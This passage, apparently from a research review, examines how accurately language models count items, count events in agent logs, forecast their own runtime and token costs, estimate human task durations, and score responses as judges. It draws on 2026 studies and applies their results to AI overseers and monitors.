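Two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, counted ten apples correctly. When a banana replaced one of the middle apples, the 3B model still answered 10 and the 7B model answered 8. In the 3B model, several layers gave the banana two to four times as much attention as an apple, but this didn't correct the count. An overseer has a similar job when it must leave one exception out of a count of many near-identical log entries.

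### Different models miscount in different ways

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They gave seven of them the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for the number of items without any written steps. They also fitted probes on 520 lists of common words, with these results for four of the models:

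| Model | Correct answers | Typical mistake | True count readable when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | A nearby even number for odd lengths | 85% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | A nearby even number for odd lengths | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | One of a few mid-sized numbers | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | Too low | 96% |

In the main test, Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list of ten common words but on only 5% of lists of eleven. It usually answered 12 for those. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right only about 7% of the time, so the high figures in the last column aren't just a product of the method.

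All seven models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings used about four times as many tokens. Miscounting is often attributed to models splitting words into awkward pieces, which should make random strings harder to count. The result rules out only the simplest version of that explanation, because random strings are also easier to tell apart.

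Even models that make the same mistake seem to make it for different reasons. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late feed-forward layer, which corrected 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In Qwen2.5-32B, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182, so it isn't a practical repair.

The mistakes also arise at different points in training. The Qwen models already favoured even numbers before their developers trained them to follow instructions, and that training strengthened the bias. OLMo 2 32B's preference for mid-sized numbers became clear only later in its training. The researchers searched OLMo's training data for an explanation and found none.

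Rephrasing the question did not remove the even-number bias, so asking the same overseer again in different words is a poor way to check its count. The bias also persisted in Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B when the researchers asked how many arguments the model would pass to a tool, which is closer to what an agent does. Having the model list the items before answering worked much better, with Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B getting 98% to 100% right and OLMo 2 32B getting at least 97%.

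### Whether models use what a probe can read

These models may represent the right count internally but fail to output it. *RepProbe* (2026), which tests how well AI models count repeated actions in videos, used a probe to read the count from the model's final internal state, and the result was more accurate than the model's stated count. The paper argues that the count was available in a form the model could have used, because the model's output layer reads the same state and is about as simple as the probe.

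But models do not always use the information available in their internal states. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested this in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A probe could read the running count at every depth the researchers checked. They then copied parts of the final internal state from one prompt into another. Copying only the part the probe reads never changed the model's answer to that of the first prompt. Copying the whole state did, even when the researchers restored the probe's part to its original value. The model's answer therefore depended on something other than the signal the probe had found.

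Cacioli's results show the same thing on a smaller scale. The logarithmic spacing was clearest in the late layers, where intervening on it had almost no effect. But both interventions changed the models' internal states only along simple directions, so the models might use the same information in a more complicated form.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internal state and small open models take less compute to study. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception because its developer studied it, but it dates from October 2024. The counting tasks are also much simpler than oversight, since none required a model to decide what counts as a violation and then count the violations in a long log.

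In principle, a company could use a probe to extract an overseer's count from its internal state and ignore the number it writes. That would require access to the internal state and examples with known counts, and the probe could still fail on longer logs. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items, its estimate was about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 items.

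## Experiments on counting

Two studies from 2026 measured how many things language models can count exactly, and their results seem to conflict on whether written reasoning helps. In one, models counted identical items, and the typical model did no better with reasoning than without it. In the other, models counted records scattered through a long text, and reasoning raised accuracy by tens of percentage points. A monitor that counts events in a log could face either kind of task.

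### How many identical items models can count

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tested 205 models without tools. Each model saw a string such as "a, a, a, a" and was asked to reply with a single integer giving the number of times "a" appeared. The string started with one item and grew until the model had clearly lost count, up to a ceiling of 3,000 items. Only exact answers earned credit.

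They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The first mistake would be a poor measure, because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model was right again at some greater length. (There are more measurements than models because the researchers tested some models both with and without reasoning.)

To find the capacity, they tried every possible cut in a model's record and checked how well two accuracy rates, one above 50% before the cut and one below 50% after it, explained all the answers. For a cut after the first k of n lengths, with c₁ correct answers before it and c₂ after it, the fit is:

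log-likelihood = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k). The capacity is the cut with the highest value, if that value exceeds the value for a single accuracy rate over the whole record by more than ln n. Suppose a model gets 49 of the first 50 lengths right and 1 of the next 10. A cut at 50 gives −8.2, and a single rate of 50/60 gives −27.0. The difference of about 19 is greater than ln 60 (about 4.1), so the model has a capacity of 50 if no other cut has a higher value.

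The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four of them) to 56 for those released in 2026. Over the same period, the median context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 could count about 620 items, but Claude Opus 4.8 could count only 133 without reasoning and 109 with it.

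Accuracy fell abruptly. In the models that the researchers rescanned, it typically went from 80% to 20% over a range of list lengths about a tenth as large as the model's capacity. GPT-5.4 was still reliable at 205 items and almost always wrong by 216. Someone who tested it on lists of up to 200 items would have had little warning of the drop.

Many wrong answers were off by just a few items, but larger errors clustered at round values. Some models gave the same round number for many different lengths, and others were off by exactly 50 or 100. In one scan, 32 of the 47 wrong answers that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave past its capacity were exactly 100 too low. It made the same mistake when it had to answer in words, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 items, so the error didn't come from writing digits. A reader would probably take 197 for the result of a careful count.

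Capacity also depends on what the model is counting. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Even with the same model and string, two scans can differ by 20% to 30%. A monitor's measured capacity may therefore not hold for a particular log.

Counting was harder still when the items to be counted were scattered among other items. Six open models that had to answer immediately were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled well when all the items were identical. A log usually mixes many kinds of event, so this result may be more relevant to monitoring than the median of 50.

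### Reasoning about identical items

The researchers could compare 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models ran out of tokens while reasoning. Giving them four times as many tokens raised the median change from zero to one item, though ten of them still had no clear counting limit.

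The researchers also classified 697 pieces of written reasoning that ended in a wrong answer:

| What the model did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Named an answer before counting, or described a method without carrying it out | 104 |
| Counted a list it was writing itself, which had drifted from the input | 247 |
| Really counted but slipped, for example on the size of the last group | 151 |
| Kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens, or never delivered its answer | 195 |

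In 434 of these cases, the final number didn't follow from the reasoning. One model counted up to 1,000 and then wrote that the count had been a simulation. Another stopped counting at 93 and answered 198, which was correct. Some models gave a number first and then "confirmed" it by several methods, so agreement between an overseer's own checks may not be independent evidence. The classification is limited because some companies reveal only a summary of a model's reasoning, and because the researchers used a language model to help sort the cases.

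### What happens to the count inside the model

As the previous section described, changing only the part of the final internal state that a probe reads almost never changed the six open models' answers. However, three of the models do use the count at the positions of the items, about halfway through the network. When the researchers shifted the count signal there, these models' answers moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift.

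They also ran two strings of different lengths through a model and replaced the internal states for the last eight to twelve items of one string with those from the other. Then they added more items. If the model was continuing the count from those states, its answer should have been the other string's count plus the number of added items. The answer matched this exactly in 10 of 13 tests on gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 on Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 on gpt-oss-120b.

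Once the count exceeded a model's capacity, the probe's reading from an early layer rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 per extra item in five of the models, and hardly at all in the sixth. At the last layer, the reading fell as the true count rose. Beyond its capacity, the model still represents size roughly, but no probe could recover an exact count.

### Counting records in a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, inserted 1 to 20 short records into essays by Paul Graham. Each record gave a different city's score in an audit, such as 86 for Seoul. The passages ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and models were asked how many records each passage contained. The researchers made twelve comparisons of answers with and without reasoning, using models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Ten compared a single model in both modes,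 and two compared separate versions from the same family.

Without reasoning, median accuracy in the 1,000-token passages was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all counts and lengths.

Reasoning became less reliable as the text got longer. Qwen3-32B averaged 98% with reasoning on passages of up to 20,000 tokens, but 73% when the test included passages of up to 100,000. Part of the drop came from running out of tokens. When a 100,000-token passage contained a single record, the model found it in 22 of 30 passages when answering immediately but in 14 of 30 when reasoning, because it reached the token limit before finishing in 12.

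To see why reasoning helped, Shan and colleagues examined attention in two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Without reasoning, the models used what the researchers call broad retrieval. As the model answered, certain attention heads spread their attention over most of the records at once, and the model had to get a number from the combined signal. Neighbouring counts were about eight times harder to tell apart for 8 to 10 records than for 1 to 3, mainly because their average internal states were closer together. This fits the earlier argument that averaging turns a count into a share, since the shares for neighbouring counts also get closer together as the counts rise.

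With reasoning, the models used targeted retrieval. They wrote down one record at a time, and before each new entry certain attention heads focused on the next record in the passage. In one example, of the attention a single head in Qwen3-8B gave to records, about 90% went to the next one. When the researchers switched off the heads most involved, the rate of failure to find the next record rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 80 in Gemma 4 E4B. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it by 10 and 7 points.

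Once the models had written their lists, they took the total from the list and no longer needed the passage. Erasing the internal states for the original records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for Gemma 4 E4B. Erasing the states for the written reasoning cut accuracy to 1% and 15%, respectively. A record missing from the list will therefore usually be missing from the total.

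Shan and colleagues caused such omissions by copying the internal state from a later entry in a list into the entry before it. Qwen3-8B then skipped a record in 24 of 30 tests and Gemma 4 E4B in 21 of 30, and the models nearly always carried on from the new place.

Models can do this without a reasoning mode. The researchers turned reasoning off and told the same two models to list every record as a bullet point and then give the total. On passages of about 10,000 tokens with up to 10 records, Qwen3-8B got the total right and listed every record exactly once in 297 of 300 cases, and Gemma 4 E4B did so in 229.

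### Why reasoning helps in one task and not the other

A difference between models can't explain the conflict, because at least two models took part in both studies:

| Model | Capacity for identical items, without → with reasoning | Average accuracy on scattered records, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25 → 28 | 45.3% → 96.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 → at least 41 | 51.8% → 93.1% |

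(Gemma 4 26B ran out of tokens when reasoning about longer strings of identical items, so 41 is a lower bound.)

A model can keep its place in a list if it can name an item and find it again. After writing "Seoul, 86", it can look for the next record after Seoul. After writing "73" for the 73rd "a", it has nothing to look for, because the 73rd and 74th look the same. A person with a pencil would cross out each letter. The model can keep writing numbers, but to stop at the right one it needs the count it is trying to find.

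Three further results from *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* support this explanation. First, long sequences of steps aren't the problem in themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 had a capacity of 89 identical items, but it could apply a list of 320 additions and subtractions in order because each line had its own text.

Second, models lose their place among identical items even when they don't have to count. When two models had to copy the string into a tool call, Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 items exactly and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. With longer strings, Gemini's copies were 50 to 200 items short, and Claude's were up to 475 items too long. A tool that opens the original file avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to copy the data.

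Third, the researchers gave Gemma 4 26B a list of swaps between named locations and asked where an object had ended up. They altered the model's internal states for the last swap so that it gave the wrong location when it answered immediately. When they let it reason first, it reread the swaps and gave the right location in 38 of 39 cases. It could work out the answer again because the text recorded each swap. A string of identical letters doesn't record how far the model has counted.

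This doesn't contradict the proof that one written token per item is enough to count, because the proof concerns a transformer whose weights let it look up each item by its position. Trained models apparently can't do this reliably when all the items look alike.

### When a list gives an exact count

Even when every item has a name, the model has to find each one. Suppose it makes an error on any given item with probability γ, and errors on different items are independent. The chance that it gets all N items right is then:

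(1 − γ)^N

If the error rate per item, γ, is 1%, a list of 20 items has a 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% chance of being entirely right, and a list of 200 has a 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance. A 95% chance of getting all 200 right would require an error rate of about 0.026%, or one item in 3,900.

An inexact list can still give a good estimate. With γ = 1% and 200 items, the model makes two errors on average, so its total is usually within a few items of the correct count.

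The formula is a simplification. A model that loses its place may miss several items together, so errors aren't always independent. Errors can also cancel out, for example when the model omits one item and lists another twice, which gives the right total from a wrong list. Shan and colleagues added an allowance for errors that don't depend on the count, then fitted the formula to the median results with reasoning. It explained 92% of the variation at counts left out of the fitting. But γ increases with the length of the text, and by an amount that is hard to predict. When they used error rates fitted on passages of up to 20,000 tokens to predict accuracy on longer ones, the predictions were typically off by 44 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma 4 31B. An error rate measured on short logs may therefore be far too low for long ones.

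Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, studied individual errors by having nine models count objects in pictures. The models could place a numbered tag on each object, and the researchers compared the tags with the objects' true positions. In one case, a model correctly tagged 24 of 25 apples and answered 24. Omissions ranged from about 15 per 100 objects for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 79 for GPT-5 mini. The final answer matched the number of tags 95% of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 37% of the time for Grok 4.5.

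Tagging rarely made the models more accurate, partly because some of them couldn't place tags precisely. Listing lines of text doesn't require this skill, so the error rates don't apply to logs, but the same kinds of error can occur. A count from a list is exact if the list contains every qualifying item once and nothing else, and the total matches the number of entries. A checker can catch repeated entries, invented entries and a wrong total, but omissions are harder to find because the checker has to read the lines that aren't on the list.

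### A monitor counting events in a log

Neither of the two main studies tested a monitor, so applying their results to monitors is an inference. The closest evidence comes from *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, in which Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about AI agents' logs. When the model could see the whole log, it counted correctly in 100% of logs with 14 relevant events but only 80% of those with 53. In one log of 150 steps, Qwen3-32B gave the wrong count for five of the eight types of action.

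Yang and colleagues report that accuracy also fell as the number of events grew when the prompt had the model list the steps. The error formula predicts this if listing lowers γ, but not to zero. If every event carried the same independent risk of error, 80% accuracy at 53 events would mean a γ of about 0.4%, and accuracy would fall to about 43% at 200 events.

A monitor might have to report how many files an agent deleted, from a log with 200 deletions. If each line has a timestamp and a file name, the monitor can list the deletions one by one and find its place again after each entry. With an error rate of 1%, it would probably report about 198. That would be accurate enough to enforce a limit of 100 deletions, but counting with code would be better for enforcing a limit of 199.

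If the log instead contains 200 identical lines that read "request failed, retrying", listing them might be no better than answering immediately. Numbering the lines before the monitor reads them should help, because each line would then have a distinct label. This expected benefit follows from the explanation above, but the experiments on identical items didn't include numbered ones.

Splitting the log into parts improves the total only if the monitor makes fewer errors per item in a shorter text, which the results of Shan and colleagues suggest it would. If γ stays at 1%, the monitor has an 82% chance of correctly counting each of ten parts with 20 deletions, but the chance that all ten counts are right is 13%, the same as for the unsplit log.

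The formula also leaves out lines that a monitor lists by mistake. Suppose 20 lines in a 5,000-line log record a rule violation, and the monitor wrongly includes one in every 1,000 of the others. It would add about five false violations, even if it found all 20 real ones. This risk is greater when the monitor has to judge whether each event qualifies, as it does with most rules. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that required them to analyse many separate pieces of text and combine the results. The leading models of the time struggled even at moderate lengths.

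## Experiments on estimating durations and costs

An overseer has to estimate an agent's future costs and the time an engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, because it can't count either from a log.

### Measuring compression

Estimates of time and cost often show compression, which means they vary less than the true quantities. Short tasks get estimates that are too long, and long tasks get estimates that are too short. (The scores that models give to essays can be compressed too.) Researchers measure this by fitting a straight line to the logarithms:

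log(estimate) = α + β · log(truth)

The slope β shows how strongly the estimates vary with the true values, and α sets their overall level. If β is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets an estimate ten times as high, though every estimate could still be three times too high. If β is 0, the line gives every task the same estimate.

With β = 0.24, a tenfold increase in the true value multiplies the estimate by 10^0.24, or about 1.7. If a 10-minute task gets an estimate of 60 minutes, a 100-minute task gets about 104 minutes and a 1,000-minute task about 181. Reversing the formula would undo the compression in principle, but it would also magnify every other error. If an estimate were 20% above the formula's prediction, the corrected figure would be about 2.1 times the true value, because 1.2^(1/0.24) ≈ 2.1.

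Compression can come from a lack of information rather than bad reasoning. If a forecaster knows only that tasks of a certain kind take about 90 minutes, its best forecast is 90 every time, which gives a slope of 0. More generally, suppose the best forecast from the available information explains a share R² of the variation in log(truth). The errors of a best forecast are uncorrelated with the forecast itself, so the forecast's covariance with the truth equals the forecast's variance, and β = R². A slope of 0.24 may therefore mean that a model has little information about the individual task and sensibly stays close to the average.

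### Agents forecasting their own runtime

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared agents' forecasts of their own runtime with their actual runtime. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from a compiled version and its documentation, and the first line they wrote had to estimate their runtime in minutes.

Opus 4.8's average forecast of 99 minutes was close to its average runtime of 85, but this was largely luck. It predicted roughly an hour and a half for most runs, and that happened to be near their average length. Individual runs lasted anywhere from 10 to 177 minutes, and its slope was 0.24, so the fitted forecast only doubled over that range. GPT-5.5's forecasts also barely varied, averaging 72 minutes, but its runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too high.

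The main experiment gave a different result. It used newer agents and 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, and the agents made their forecasts and did the tasks in separate sessions.

| Agent | Tasks | Slope β | Forecast relative to runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Rebuilding programs | 0.24 | 1.2 times |
| GPT-5.5 | Rebuilding programs | 0.19 | 4.1 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 222 mixed tasks | 0.89 | 1.3 times |
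| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 mixed tasks | 0.89 | about 3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 222 mixed tasks | 1.12 | 1.4 times |

(The last column compares arithmetic means in the first two rows and uses geometric means in the others.)

The slopes near 1 don't prove that the newer agents are better at forecasting a particular run, because the models, the tasks and the timing of the question all changed. The range of tasks probably matters a lot. The 222 tasks included multiple-choice questions and projects that took hours, so an agent could get a slope near 1 just by knowing that projects take longer than questions. That knowledge doesn't help when every task is to rebuild a program. A slope measured on a mixed set of tasks can hide compression within each kind of task.

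Individual forecasts were still poor. They were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too high. Older models also overestimated. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that on tasks that took at most 90 seconds, GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times its actual runtime and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents how long a finished run had taken. Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07 while its transcript contained timestamps and other clues about time. Without those clues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two agents. (Much of the error came from multiple-choice questions. On the remaining tasks, the three agents missed by factors of 1.4 to 2.0.)

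An overseer can calculate elapsed time from the start and end times if the log records both. If someone removes the timestamps to shorten the log, the overseer has to estimate it.

### Agents forecasting their own costs

Providers charge for AI models by the token, so the number of tokens an agent uses largely determines its cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models predict their own token use on 500 real software problems. The models could inspect the code and run commands before predicting.

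Predicted and actual token use were weakly to moderately correlated, at 0.39 or less. All eight models underestimated their use, and their predictions for input tokens (the text a model reads) stayed in a narrow range even when actual use reached millions. The agents in *AgentTime* mostly overestimated their runtime, so a correction that works for time forecasts would make cost forecasts worse.

Costs are easy to underestimate because an agent rereads its whole history in every round. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens. After 20 rounds the agent has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens, and after 40 rounds it has read 1,640,000. An agent that estimates 20 rounds but needs 40 will underestimate the tokens it reads by about three quarters.

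Token use also varies by chance, which no forecast can predict. When the same agent attempted the same problem four times, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in the most extreme cases it was thirty times the lowest. For two of the older Claude models, the forecast itself cost more than twice as much as the task, although for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much. Bai and colleagues conclude that these forecasts are useful only as a rough signal, for example to warn a user before a run that is likely to be expensive.

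Forecasts can improve once a run has started, because the tokens already used are recorded and only the rest need estimating. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a forecaster that updates this way without calling a language model. Its average error was 14.5% lower than that of the best alternative they tested, a modest gain. Enforcing a budget still requires a counter like the ones in Khan's tests.

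### Estimating how long people would have taken

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) relies on estimates that are harder to check. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long the user spent on it with AI. It estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI reduced that time by about 80%. From these estimates, Anthropic calculated that current models could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year over a decade, if the whole economy adopted them.

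Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their working time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each task's title and description, while the developers who had made their own estimates knew the code.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
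| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ordered the tasks almost as well as the developers did, but its estimates were much more compressed and more often too high. Strong compression is expected with so little information. Even an ideal forecaster whose forecasts had a log correlation of 0.46 with the truth would have a slope of only 0.46², or about 0.21.

Claude's estimates were also far more consistent than accurate. On a separate set of conversations, estimates from reworded prompts correlated with the original estimates at 0.89 to 0.93.

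Averaging over 100,000 conversations also doesn't remove a bias that the estimates share. Suppose Claude estimates that a task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, a saving of 80%. If the task would have taken 45 minutes without AI, the saving is 60%. The growth calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two times, which would fall from ln 5 ≈ 1.61 to ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If every estimate had this error, the growth figure would fall from 1.8 points to about 1.0. Anthropic says real tasks may be somewhat shorter than Claude estimates, but the growth figure uses the estimates without correction. The check also covered only software tasks, and only the time without AI.

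METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a similar method more cautiously. It had GPT-5 read summaries of 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. On 34 sessions that staff had also estimated, GPT-5 was usually within a factor of two to three of the staff estimates, and most of its errors were overestimates.

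The two sets of estimates had a log correlation of 0.83, which METR points out is higher than the developers' 0.67 in Anthropic's test. But the developers' estimates were compared with recorded times, while GPT-5's were compared only with people's estimates. GPT-5 also saw the finished work.

According to these estimates, the seven people did their AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster than they would have without AI. METR treats those figures as a "soft upper bound" and says they are precise enough to tell a speedup of 1 from one of 10 or 100, but not much more than that. If GPT-5's time estimates are twice as long as they should be, the person at 13 was still 6.5 times faster with AI, but the person at 1.5 was slower.

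Asking several models doesn't establish how long work takes either. Epoch AI, a research group, had three models estimate how long each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex code would take unassisted. The models agreed closely on which changes would take longer, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Yet on the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of disagreement, because multiplying all of one model's estimates by 2.5 leaves the correlation unchanged.

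Epoch AI responded by taking the median of the three estimates and sorting the results into broad ranges. Having the models reason for longer made little difference. In a sample of 20 changes, it shifted the median estimate by 10% and moved one change into a different range.

The main finding was that on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, core contributors produced work that the models estimated would take more than 24 hours unassisted. No engineer could do that much alone in a day. But if the estimates are double the true values, the threshold is really 12 hours, which an engineer could manage on a long day. The rise from 1% at the end of 2025 is more reliable than the 24-hour claim, provided the models' bias stayed the same.

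### Asking which task takes longer

Models can often rank tasks correctly by duration even when their time estimates are wrong. In *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro estimated how long people had taken to solve a set of cybersecurity challenges. The models got the order broadly right but consistently overestimated the times.

Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, therefore asked GPT-5.2 only for comparisons. They wanted to know how workers in 876 US occupations divide their day among tasks. When they first asked a model for the times directly, the answers added up to more hours than people work. They then switched to a method with three steps:

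1. For every pair of tasks in an occupation, GPT-5.2 chose which one takes longer each time someone does it. The researchers discarded ties and uncertain answers and combined the rest into a ranking.
2. Government surveys supplied how often workers do each task.
3. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a set of constraints, computed the times. They had to follow the ranking and add up to seven hours a day.

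A ranking and a total aren't enough to determine how long each task takes, though. Suppose a job involves one report, two meetings and ten phone calls a day, ranked in that order from longest to shortest. A 180-minute report, 60-minute meetings and 12-minute calls add up to seven hours, but so do a 300-minute report, 30-minute meetings and 6-minute calls.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added two assumptions to choose between such answers. Neighbouring tasks in the ranking must differ by a minimum amount, and among the remaining solutions the program picks the one with the largest difference between the longest and shortest tasks. In the example, a minimum difference of 5 minutes would give a 410-minute report, 5-minute meetings and calls that take no time. A minimum of 100 minutes would give a 220-minute report and 100-minute meetings, and at 110 minutes no solution would exist. The final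 numbers can therefore depend heavily on the minimum difference, which came from neither the model nor the surveys.

For 64% of occupations, the constraints couldn't all hold at once, so the researchers dropped the ranking constraint for at least one task, starting with the shortest. They compared the resulting task order with workers' rankings in five occupations, with 10 or 11 workers each. Its rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the workers' combined ranking was 0.50 to 0.66, about as high as a typical individual worker's. This supports the order of the tasks, but nobody compared the computed hours with recorded ones.

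Comparisons also get harder when tasks take similar amounts of time. In Garikaparthi's experiments, models were nearly perfect at predicting which of two randomly chosen tasks would take them longer. On 26 deliberately difficult pairs, they were right 46% to 58% of the time, close to guessing. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 right when the task that looked harder was quicker. Many of those differences were tiny, such as 9.4 seconds against 10.1, so such mistakes would rarely matter for a schedule, but they suggest that the models judged by apparent difficulty.

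Liu and colleagues avoid asking a model about time altogether. They record which AI models solve which tasks and fit this formula for the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates stronger from weaker models. Tasks that people have timed are then used to convert difficulty into human time. Each extra unit of b multiplies the time by about 2.26.

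On the cybersecurity challenges, 92% of the method's estimates were between half and twice the recorded human time. The method also did better than direct estimates on a set of coding tasks, where the direct estimates from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were compressed. But it needs results from many models on the same task, which an overseer looking at a one-off task doesn't have. The researchers also left out challenges that no model had solved.

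### Good averages and single cases

Opus 4.8's forecasts in the program-rebuilding study would have been quite useful for planning a large batch of runs, but only if the batch had the same mix of short and long tasks. For 100 similar runs, the forecasts would have totaled 165 hours, and the actual time would have been 142. If a line with a slope of 0.24 passes through the two averages, the forecasts for 100 tasks of 10 minutes each would total about 99 hours, but the tasks would take only 17.

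The same forecasts would work poorly for deciding whether a particular run has gone wrong. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a run lasts more than twice as long as its forecast. On the same line, a task that normally takes 10 minutes has a forecast of 59, so the alarm would go off at 118 minutes, and an agent could be stuck for well over an hour and a half before then. A task that normally takes 177 minutes has a forecast of 118, so the alarm would go off at 236 minutes, when the run is only a third longer than usual. The monitor would miss problems in short tasks and raise false alarms on long ones, even though the forecasts were only 16% too high on average. If the company has timed similar tasks before, it would be better to base the alarm on those records.

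## Experiments on scoring scales and risk levels

A score such as 85 out of 100 has no true value to check it against, unlike a runtime forecast, which anyone can compare with the actual runtime. Researchers can still test how finely a judge's scores distinguish between responses, and whether the scores change when only the scale changes.

### Effective levels

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 whole-number values, but a judge that scores almost everything 80, 85 or 90 gets little use out of them. Counting the distinct values a judge uses overstates its resolution, because a score it gave once counts as much as a score it gave thousands of times. The number of effective levels corrects for this:

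effective levels = 1 / Σp²

Here p is the share of responses that received a given score, and the sum is over all scores. Suppose a judge gives 85 to half of the responses, 75 to 30% and 65 to 20%. Then Σp² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the judge has 1/0.38 ≈ 2.6 effective levels. Σp² is also the chance that two responses picked at random get the same score, so this judge gives tied scores to 38% of pairs, and an 85 shows only that it placed the response in the top half.

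Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in five formats. In three formats, the judge rated each response separately. In another, it compared each response with one fixed alternative, and in the last, with every other response to the same prompt. They then checked how often each judge's top pick was among the responses GPT-4 had earlier scored highest. Picking at random would match 36% of the time.

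| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top pick matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

On the 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and 99.6% of their scores were multiples of five. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 70% of the responses at 85, 75, 65 or 45. The scale has about twenty times as many values as a 1–5 scale, but only two to three times as many effective levels.

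Having more levels doesn't make a judge more accurate. A judge that added random digits to its scores would have far more effective levels but provide no more information. Similarly, when the judges compared every pair of responses to a prompt, their scores had 14 to 28 effective levels, but the judges' top picks matched GPT-4's only 38% to 54% of the time. This was partly because the judges favoured responses by position, and the researchers always presented them in the same order. For prompts with four responses, Nemotron-3-Nano picked the first one 67.5% of the time. When it compared a response with itself, it called a tie in only 42% of cases.

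A judge can also use far fewer levels than its scale offers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. In one set of 15, every score was 3.5 or 7.5. The model's justifications were coherent legal analyses, but its scores gave little more information than a pass or fail.

### What ties do to selection

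A company that keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt has to break ties at random. When Gondara and colleagues used an accept-or-reject verdict, they had to break ties this way for more than three quarters of the prompts.

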